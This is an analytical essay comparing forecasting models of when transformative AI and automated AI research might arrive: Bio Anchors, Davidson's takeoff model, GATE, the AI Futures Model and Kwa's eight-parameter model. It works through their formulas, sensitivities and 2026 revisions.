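Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a company could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies would change the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She began with a probability distribution over the compute this would take with the algorithms of 2020. Since no such AI existed, she used the human brain and the processes that produced it as reference points, or anchors. The medians below, in arithmetic operations, come from Epoch AI's summary of the model:

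| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
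| Long horizon | Brain-like network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | | 10% |

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. For these, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model needs to do as much thinking as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network), about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K and α determine how many training examples a network of that size needs. H is the length of each example, or more exactly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. It describes the training process, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes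 what a finished model can do. With examples of about eight hours and one example per parameter, the formula gives roughly 10³⁵ operations, about three times Cotra's median for the medium horizon.

She then lowered the probability of compute requirements that companies could already afford. The game-playing AI AlphaStar used 10²³ operations, and if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and hardly affected most of the other anchors.

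The other half of the model covers the supply of compute. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

A simplified version uses a single requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Suppose that at the start of 2025 the largest training run costs $1 billion and performs 4 × 10²⁶ operations. By then, five years of better algorithms have cut the requirement to a quarter, but it is still 19 million times what the run supplies. Each year, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much compute, spending grows 1.41-fold and algorithms become 1.32 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 2.46-fold:

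log(19,000,000) / log(2.46) = 18.6 years

Supply therefore meets the requirement in 2043. Cotra's full calculation covers the whole distribution and limits how far prices can fall, spending can grow and algorithms can improve, which makes the date later. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model overstated the chance of very early dates because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance over longer periods, because researchers would probably find other ways to build transformative AI.

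### The Full Takeoff Model

Bio Anchors assumes that AI has no effect on the pace of research before the milestone. Davidson dropped this assumption in a 2023 report, also written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In his model, AI becomes able to do one cognitive task after another as effective compute grows, until it can do all of them. His best guess was that training AI that can do all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Crossing that gap takes ten years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and four years if it grows tenfold a year.

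Two kinds of feedback speed up the move from 20% to 100% automation. Investors who see what AI can do spend more on chips and research, and AI does a growing part of the research itself. If AI does 20% of research tasks in almost no time, the other 80% take four-fifths as long as the whole job used to, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast, unless a shortage of compute slows it down. In Davidson's model, the extra research improves algorithms and chips, with diminishing returns. In his simulations, automation shortened the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

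The size of the gap is also a guess. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a network three times as large, trained on three times as much data, takes roughly ten times the compute. If chimpanzees could not do even 20% of human cognitive tasks, the gap might be only tenfold. But AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it might be able to do the easiest 20% long before the rest, which would make the gap far wider than 10,000-fold.

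Anyone can test such changes on the website described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which also summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs. Davidson's own settings gave full automation in about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the median at 2043.

In 2025, John Crox updated two of the model's inputs. Using measured growth in compute and algorithms moved the date to late 2034, while lowering the compute requirement alone moved it to 2032. Making both changes moved it to late 2028. His average over several scenarios was 2030.

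The evidence for the first change is much better, because growth rates come from data on real training runs. Crox lowered the requirement based on his judgment that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a range of 1% to 10%. He combined this with Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a million times as much effective compute, and got a requirement of 2 × 10³² operations, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

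### GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of task automation and economic growth. It calculates how much people will invest rather than extrapolating from past spending, and it adds adjustment costs that make very rapid investment more expensive. In its central loop, investment pays for the compute to train and run AI, more capable AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI, and with median settings it reaches AGI in 2034.

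In GATE, the first economic signal is a surge in AI investment, because future automation makes chips worth far more than they currently earn. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) concludes that the model supports much larger AI investment than companies were making. The second signal is faster output growth, which starts while people still do many of the tasks. In the last stage, AI can do nearly all tasks, so labor no longer limits output, and growth depends on how fast the economy can build more chips and other capital.

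By late 2026 the investment surge was visible, but faster economic growth had not followed. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical podcast episode, points out that GATE's default scenario has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. That would add about $28 trillion to world output in one year, over 200 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The default timing is almost certainly wrong, although the order of events could still be right. In GATE, growth speeds up years before AGI arrives, so forecasters can find such errors early, which is an advantage over Bio Anchors.

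Epoch AI published a review of the model by Ben Golub, who called some of its assumptions about costs controversial but valued having equations on paper as "a starting point to argue about".

### The growth rates that data corrected

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in the early 2020s, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and on the price of compute. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at 1.3-fold a year, compared with threefold in Epoch AI's data.

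The simplified calculation shows how much each correction matters. It keeps the requirement at 3 × 10³⁴ operations and changes only the growth rates:

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, from 2025 | 2.5-fold | 2043 |
| Measured growth in compute only | 4.8-fold | 2035 |
| Measured algorithmic progress only | 5.6-fold | 2032 |
| Both | 10.8-fold | 2030 |

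Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match an early classifier fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly, as they could for a fixed benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the gains. Threefold progress a year means that the compute needed halves every seven or eight months.

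Cotra warned that she spent less time on the rate of algorithmic progress than on any other input. But she gave it a single value for each anchor, while she gave the training compute requirement a distribution many orders of magnitude wide. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using a single value and guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster. A range of growth rates would have given early dates more probability. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022.

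### The requirement that data cannot correct

The compute requirement can't be similarly corrected. The medians of the lowest and highest anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, a gap that would take 33 years to cross at Cotra's growth rates and about 13 years at the measured ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he saw no reason to trust the anchors. He also expected a new kind of AI whose advantages could not be measured on a scale of algorithmic efficiency. Most progress so far can be measured on that scale reasonably well, but this doesn't show where on the scale transformative AI lies.

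The choice of requirement also gives forecasters a lot of freedom. One early reader put his own estimates into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. A critic objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from an intuition and looking for inputs that fit it. The reader replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

Defenders answer that the model is meant to state the uncertain quantity openly. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra announced her work, argued that the framework assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is a worse bottleneck than compute can put more probability on high requirements and enter a different rate of improvement, so the disagreement becomes a difference in the inputs to the same calculation.

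Holden Karnofsky claims less for the model in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, treating it as a tool for informing timelines and not as a complete forecast. He thinks it is better at setting bounds than at picking a year. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, for example, he calls the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning improves much faster than natural selection. Anyone who accepts that anchor as an upper limit on the training compute needed has a reason to expect transformative AI eventually, even without trusting the other anchors.

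The defence is convincing on transparency. Critics could trace the model's main error to one input within a few years, which they could not have done if Cotra had only announced that she expected transformative AI in 2050. But stating a guess openly does not make it more accurate, and the model's date is not independent evidence for the compute requirement the forecaster put into it.

When growth is fast, an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date less. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than expected, the milestone arrives about three years later at the measured rates and nearly eight years later at Cotra's. But training budgets cannot keep growing at the recent pace for long, so a high requirement could delay the milestone by much more than three years.

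Each time effective compute passes a level without producing transformative AI, that level becomes less plausible as the requirement. At the measured growth rates, the largest training runs of late 2026 would have used the equivalent of about 10³¹ operations with 2020 algorithms, which is 1,000 times the lifetime anchor's median. This counts heavily against the lifetime anchor, but that anchor had only 5% of the weight, so the overall median hardly changes.

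Partial automation may be more informative, because in Davidson's model it shows how far AI still has to go. If the 26% of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude led in August counted as 26% automation, the best models would have just entered the 10,000-fold gap. At 10.7-fold growth a year, they would cross it in a little under four years, even without feedback. But Claude did that work under human supervision, and the size of the gap remains a guess.

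These models have no input for a striking demonstration. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, did not change the price of compute, the amount companies spend or the measured efficiency of algorithms. A forecaster impressed by the proof could lower the compute requirement by hand, but could not tell from it whether to divide by 10 or by 1,000. At the measured growth rates, dividing by 10 brings the forecast date forward by about one year, and dividing by 1,000 brings it forward by about three.

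METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is easier to use because both Bio Anchors and Davidson's model include the pace of algorithmic progress. Bio Anchors takes it as an input, while Davidson's model calculates it, so the finding can be used to check that model's estimate of the feedback from automation. The AI Futures Model uses measured capabilities more directly, setting its compute requirement from the trend in time horizons.

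## The AI Futures Model and a simpler version of it

The AI Futures Model takes its compute requirement from METR's time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain, so its forecast depends on a guess about the shape of the time-horizon trend. Changing that guess alone can move the date of an Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* leaves out time horizons and still gives a date in the early 2030s. However, the two models share several assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and data from before 2025 can hardly test either.

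### The model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast when there would be a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated the trend in METR's 80% time horizon until the horizon was long enough for such an AI. The other started with the date when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, then added estimates of how long AI would take to progress from that benchmark to real work.

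The first version started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about ten years. Getting there takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months if every doubling takes 4.5. But the authors gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for n doublings is then

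time = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Here T is the length of the first doubling and d is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. With T at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the same 16.3 doublings take only 37 months. The model also included a speedup of research by AI along the way, which shortened both paths. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for the superhuman coder was January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one.

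In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, mainly of the superexponential curve. As the number of doublings n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T / (1 − d) = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months, however short it was at the start. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes requires 36 more doublings, which add 13 years to the exponential path but only eight months to the superexponential one.

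The model had also fixed d at 0.9, with no uncertainty. To show how little the data supported this, titotal fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

### What the authors changed

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, accepts some of these points. The most important mistake showed up when titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier. AI Futures Project traced this to a bug. It had estimated that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. Halfway between the two, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06, but Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above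 1, which gives 1.87.

Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. That fix, corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own corrections together moved Lifland's median in the first version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500.

They kept the superexponential curve and now think it deserved more than 45% of the weight. Their first argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. The second is that long tasks mostly require general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. An AI that has learned these well enough for a one-year project may need to learn little more for a two-year one.

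The first argument holds if AI eventually surpasses people at all coding, but it only shows that the curve must bend at some point. It could stay close to exponential until long after AC. The second argument suggests an earlier bend, but titotal pointed out that AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones.

The authors also have a reasonable answer to the 15-nanosecond example. They tie the doubling time to the AI's ability, so a forecaster who starts with a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. On the original curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling. Tying the two together makes the curve coherent, but the date still depends on d, and the authors agree that past data provide little evidence about its value.

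### How the AI Futures Model works

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both versions with a single model in December and put full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had. About two of the five years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before full automation. The old model had equated a lasting doubling of research productivity with a lasting doubling of the pace of progress, which ignores that ideas get harder to find. Adding experiment compute, projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and revising other parameters each added about a year. The largest correction was therefore to the effect of automation, rather than to the curve that titotal had mainly criticised.

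The new model starts with projections of the leading AI company's compute and staff. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders.

The model next estimates how much effective compute AC needs, which is the only step that uses time horizons. METR's trend relates time horizons to dates. The model converts the dates into effective compute and extends the trend to the horizon that the forecaster has chosen for AC. Because the converted trend depends on effective compute instead of dates, a chip shortage slows the growth of the horizon, and faster research speeds it up.

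The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and reaches 100% at the level required for AC. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest. The model lets plentiful work on one task make up slightly for scarce work on another. If AI can do a share f of the tasks in unlimited amounts, total coding labour rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − f))^1.5

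At 90% automation, this is a 32-fold increase. But adding workers in parallel is less useful than making each one faster, so the model takes roughly the square root, which reduces the increase to 5.6-fold. It then combines coding labour with experiment compute to get the rate at which the company can run experiments. Labour and compute are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87.

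The value of the experiments depends on research taste. The model gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, beginning with the weakest. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly at first and then quickly. The model extends the same pattern to AI better than any human, so an AI three times as far above the median as the 99.9th-percentile researcher has a taste of about 50. Kwa has no idea whether this is realistic, and there is no human to compare it with.

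Finally, the model calculates how fast software improves:

growth in software efficiency = (research taste × rate of experiments) / (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more coding and improves AI's taste, and the calculation repeats. The feedback comes mainly from coding before AC, and increasingly from taste on the way to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and beyond. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings, better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of AI's effect on research faster than the last.

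### Which parameters are measured

Kwa counts 33 parameters in the model, and its authors say that only some of them rest on data. The table gives the basis for the most important ones, with values from December 2025 to April 2026:

| Parameter | Median or range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the horizon | 4 to 5.5 months | Measured, with a judgement about whether the recent pace will last |
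| Compute of the leading company | Varies by year | Estimated from data up to the present, then projected |
| AI's present effect on coding | Like having 1.8 times as many engineers | Judged from weak evidence |
| Horizon needed for AC | 1 year (Kokotajlo) or 125 years (Lifland) | Judged |
| Ratio of each doubling's difficulty to the last | 0.92 | Largely judged |
| Research speed-up from unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 times (90% interval) | Judged |
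| How fast AI's research taste improves | 2.1 (Lifland) or 3.0 (Kokotajlo) | Judged from how fast AI passed through the human range at other skills |

The horizon data are the best evidence in the table, but the forecaster still has to choose how long a horizon AC requires. Lifland's 125 years means tasks that would take one person 125 years, or a large team a year or more. He thinks AC must handle longer tasks, and more reliably, than Daniel Kokotajlo does, and the two count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Kwa considers even a three-year horizon far more than AI needs to automate most coding.

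In a comment for the AI Futures Project in April 2026, Lifland calculated how much such disagreements affect the forecast. Kokotajlo's settings gave AC in June 2028. Changing his doubling time from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved this to October 2028, and raising the required horizon from 1 year to 125 moved it to December 2029. Lifland's own settings gave November 2029, so these two parameters accounted for essentially the whole gap. An advantage of the model is that it can trace a disagreement to specific parameters, which would be impossible from the forecast dates alone, but it doesn't help to decide who is right about the required horizon.

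### The parameter that can move AC by two decades

The ratio d is now called the doubling difficulty growth factor. It compares the increase in effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon with the increase needed for the previous one. When d is 1, every doubling is equally hard, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Doublings get easier if d is below 1 and harder if it is above 1.

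A simplified calculation shows why this number matters so much. Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of half an hour and the next doubling takes 5.5 months. A one-year horizon is then 12 doublings away, and a 125-year horizon is 19 away. If effective compute keeps growing at a constant rate, the formula for the sum of the doublings gives these waiting times:

| Doubling difficulty growth factor | Wait for a 1-year horizon | Wait for a 125-year horizon |
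|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.92 | 3.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 5.5 years | 8.7 years |
| 1.05 | 7.3 years | 14 years |

How much the horizon required for AC affects the forecast depends on the growth factor. At a factor of 0.85, where doublings get easier quickly, requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of 1 year adds less than four months. At 1.05, it adds almost seven years.

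The full model spreads the dates out even more because compute and staff grow more slowly in its later years, which delays the slow paths further. A factor of 1 can therefore delay AC to 2049, while the simple calculation starting in 2026 gives 2034. Kokotajlo, who sets a lower requirement, found that a factor of 1 delayed his date by only five years, from 2029 to 2034.

Lifland tried to estimate the factor by judging how hard different doublings are, without first checking what his answers implied. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave about 0.93. Comparing steps of weeks with steps of years gave about 0.7. He kept a single value for the whole curve and chose a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits past horizons poorly. If his intuitions are right, the model is too optimistic about the next few doublings and too pessimistic about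 the later ones.

That is a careful way to guess, but anyone's intuition about year-long tasks could easily be off by more than the difference between 0.92 and 1. The AI Futures Project itself later listed the required horizon and the dispute over this factor as huge weaknesses of the method.

### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa's response was to build a model that doesn't use time horizons. He spent about 15 hours on it and published it in February 2026. It consists of two equations:

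S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_hac))

The first equation calculates how fast software improves, and the second calculates how much research AI can automate as a result. METR gives these meanings and values for the symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value or range |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| S′ | The rate at which S increases | Calculated |
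| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |
| f | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| α and ζ | Returns to labour and to compute | Add up to between 0.8 and 1, of which labour's part is 12% to 35% |
| β | How quickly software improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
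| v | How quickly growth in effective compute leads to automation | 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| E_hac | Effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks | Follows from the value of f in 2026 |
| σ | The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) | |

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does 37.5% of the tasks, the same people can put 1.6 times as much labour into each of the rest, and if it does 99%, they can put in 100 times as much. Kwa assumes that automated tasks are never the bottleneck and that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another.

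Because of the exponent α, automation raises research output much less than it raises labour per remaining task. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation multiplies labour per remaining task by 62.5 but research output by only 62.5^0.21, or about 2.4. Compute has a larger exponent and keeps growing, so it accounts for much of the progress even when nearly all tasks are automated. This helps explain why changing the split between labour and compute hardly changes Kwa's dates.

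### Working the model by hand

The second equation becomes simpler when written in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of f / (1 − f):

log-odds of automation = v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_hac)

Every time effective compute grows by a given factor, the log-odds rise by the same amount. In early 2026, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If 1/v is 3, the log-odds rise each year by

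ln(13) / 3 = 2.565 / 3 = 0.86

Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks, the middle of Kwa's range, at the start of 2026. The log-odds were then ln(0.375 / 0.625), or −0.51. At 99% they are ln(0.99 / 0.01), or 4.60. At 0.86 a year, that rise of 5.11 takes about six years, so AI reaches 99% around the end of 2031.

Kwa's write-up gives both mid-2032 and late 2032 as the median of his simulations. The hand calculation comes close because the effects it leaves out partly cancel. Automation speeds up software progress, but improvements get harder to find, and compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029.

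Changing one assumption at a time shows what the date depends on:

| Change to the hand calculation | Years from January 2026 | 99% automation reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | End of 2031 |
| 1/v is 1.5 | 3.0 | End of 2028 |
| 1/v is 4.2 | 8.4 | Spring 2034 |
| AI starts at 25% of tasks | 6.7 | Late 2032 |
| AI starts at 50% of tasks | 5.4 | Spring 2031 |
| Software efficiency grows threefold a year | 7.5 | Mid-2033 |

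The speed of automation, v, matters much more than its starting point. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, v also matters a great deal, as does β, which the hand calculation leaves out. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, his median date is only 2034.

The last row shows a weakness in the model. Kwa uses a single value of five for the growth of software efficiency, although he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in forecasting timelines. In Epoch AI's data, the growth is about threefold, and the same input was the largest error in Bio Anchors. Using a range would not necessarily change Kwa's median, but it would widen the spread of his dates.

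The forecast date also depends on the choice of 99% as the milestone. At the same pace, AI reaches 90% in early 2029 and 99.9% in late 2034. AI never reaches 100% in Kwa's model, so the forecaster has to choose a lower level as the milestone. At 99%, people still do 1% of the tasks, and if those include choosing the research direction, the AI may fall well short of an SAR.

### What each model leaves out

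Kwa meant several of his simplifications to make the forecast conservative. His model has no superexponential growth in horizons and no point at which AI can do everything. The AI Futures Model allows full automation by using an S-curve that would level off at 105%, which Kwa finds somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Model also assumes that one coding task can substitute slightly for another. With unlimited AI labour and 90% automation, coding labour rises 32-fold under that assumption, compared with tenfold under Kwa's.

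Kwa's use of the Cobb-Douglas formula to combine labour and compute is a simplification that works in the other direction. Lifland avoided the formula because it implies infinite progress from infinite compute. Kwa replies that the choice of formula doesn't matter much because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period. This is reasonable for his model, where AI never does all the work, but not for the AI Futures Model, where the supply of coding labour can rise much further once automation is complete.

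The more important difference is that the AI Futures Model treats research taste as a separate skill, so it can describe an AI that writes all the code but chooses experiments badly. Kwa treats research and coding tasks as a single range that AI gradually automates as it improves. His model is therefore less useful for estimating the delay between AC and SAR, and he does not use it to forecast what happens after SAR. If tasks that require taste turn out to be much harder to automate than the rest, his S-curve will be too optimistic near the top.

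Neither model includes the wider economy, so falling AI revenue cannot reduce investment in compute, whereas it can in GATE. The AI Futures Model also assumes that data improve at the same pace as algorithms. Lifland corrected for such omissions by hand in December 2025, moving his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2085. Most of the adjustment was for unknown mistakes and for a possible shortage of data.

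Kwa draws a bolder conclusion from his model. Writing for METR, he argues that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. The exception for a wall makes the claim much weaker, since most people who expect later dates also expect some obstacle. Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was more uncertain overall than his simulations implied.

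Kwa also takes the similar dates as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. The dates do show that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require superexponential horizons. But he took his parameter ranges partly from other timelines models, and he modeled his compute projection after 2030 on the one in the AI Futures Model. If compute grows much more slowly than both models assume, both forecasts will be too early.

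Kwa's model is much easier to check. A reader can reproduce its main result with a calculator, see which numbers matter and notice that one of them has no range. The AI Futures Model has a website where anyone can change the settings and get a new date, but it is harder to see why the date changed. Even Kwa, who builds such models, needed about an hour with two members of the team before he felt he understood it. Its extra detail is worth having for questions about research taste, which Kwa's model can't answer. But most of its 33 parameters affect the date of AC far less than the two or three that set the horizon curve.

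### Why older data can't test them

A natural way to test a model is to start it several years in the past and compare its output with what happened. Kwa thinks this is probably not feasible for his model, because AI automated very little research before 2025 and automation is the main effect he is modelling.

If we run the hand calculation backwards, with the log-odds rising by 0.86 a year, AI could do about 10% of research tasks at the start of 2024 and 20% at the start of 2025. With α at 0.21, automation would have sped up research by about 2% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Nobody can measure the pace of algorithmic progress precisely enough to detect such a small change, so a model in which AI had no effect on research would fit the older data just as well.

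The AI Futures Model implies more about the past, because METR's horizons go back to 2019. But its trend is based on those horizons, so a good fit is not an independent test. The model also gives little weight to the earliest AIs, which METR measured on a different kind of task. And titotal's two curves showed that curves can fit the same points well and still predict very different futures.

There is even less data for testing the feedback from automation. After fixing the bug in the *AI 2027* model, the AI Futures Project compared the model's figures for past research speed-ups with estimates from six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo. It acknowledges that it had no measurements to use instead. The comparison can show whether a model matches its authors' beliefs, which the buggy version did not, but those beliefs could be wrong.

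Data from 2025 onwards should be more useful. Kwa has suggested comparing AI's effect on research at two different times to find out how quickly automation is rising. If AI could do 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the log-odds rose by 0.88, almost exactly the rate in the worked example. But small errors in the first figure have large effects:

| Share automated in January 2025 | Labour uplift | 99% automation reached at the same pace |
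|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | Early 2029 |
| 20% | 1.25 | Late 2031 |
| 30% | 1.43 | Early 2041 |

To tell these cases apart, we would need to know whether AI made researchers 11% or 43% more productive at the start of 2025. Staff impressions aren't reliable enough to answer this, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work. For this reason, Lifland doubts that uplift gives much more precise forecasts than time horizons do, although in early 2026 he and Kwa both thought uplift might become the better indicator by the end of the year.

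## How the models were revised in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time towards earlier dates. In April, the main reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. In August, the team added evidence from programmers' productivity and company revenue, and its dates hardly changed. METR then measured faster progress at Anthropic, which contradicted the model. Five days later, on 10 November, the team forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

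| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Little changed | Little changed |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The December dates revised earlier forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had given 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was then 2030. By December, his median for the Automated Coder (AC), a slightly easier milestone, was 2032.

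Comparing the April and November rows understates the latest change, because SAR is a harder milestone than AC. Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved at least a year earlier in under three months. A little of that shift may come from a change in the forecasts' assumptions. Until August, the team had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Since then, it has assumed that companies go as fast as the technology permits.

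### April: a faster trend in time horizons

For the April update, AI Futures Project switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the new data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that AC requires from three years to one, a judgement he made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

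A rough calculation separates the effects of the two changes. If the best AI has an 80% horizon of half an hour and each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before (close to the model's median assumption), AC is 46 months away under Kokotajlo's old settings. Shortening the doubling time reduces the wait to 34 months, and also lowering the required horizon reduces it to 32. Most of the revision therefore came from the doubling time, which is the better-measured parameter. Part of that change was a correction, because METR's new tasks had altered its estimates for older models.

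The team also gave some weight to the pace of events, which was about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* and would put AC in 2028 if it continued. It gave a little weight to the views of some researchers at AI companies, who were still predicting automated research sooner than the team did. The team noted that if nobody at the companies had expected AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then.

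### August: uplift and revenue

The August update, by Lifland and colleagues, added two ways to set the requirement for AC that don't need a time horizon. The one they preferred uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method extrapolates the amount above 1:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

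Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028, almost the same date as the April estimate based on time horizons. The revenue method relies on a past pattern in which the leading company's revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecaster also has to guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching AC.

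Other changes in August had opposing effects on the forecasts. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, after seeing unpublished test results from P-Zero Research. The team also changed the model to include the time it takes to train a new AI with better algorithms, which slowed predicted progress after AC. Lifland used his judgement to move his dates later, to allow for unknown mistakes. The model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered to 60% because it seemed overconfident.

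All three methods gave nearly the same date, which Kokotajlo found striking and took as some reason for greater confidence. But the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because one person had guessed the inputs to all three methods and the same model turned each result into a forecast. An error in how the model represented AI speeding up research would have affected all three forecasts.

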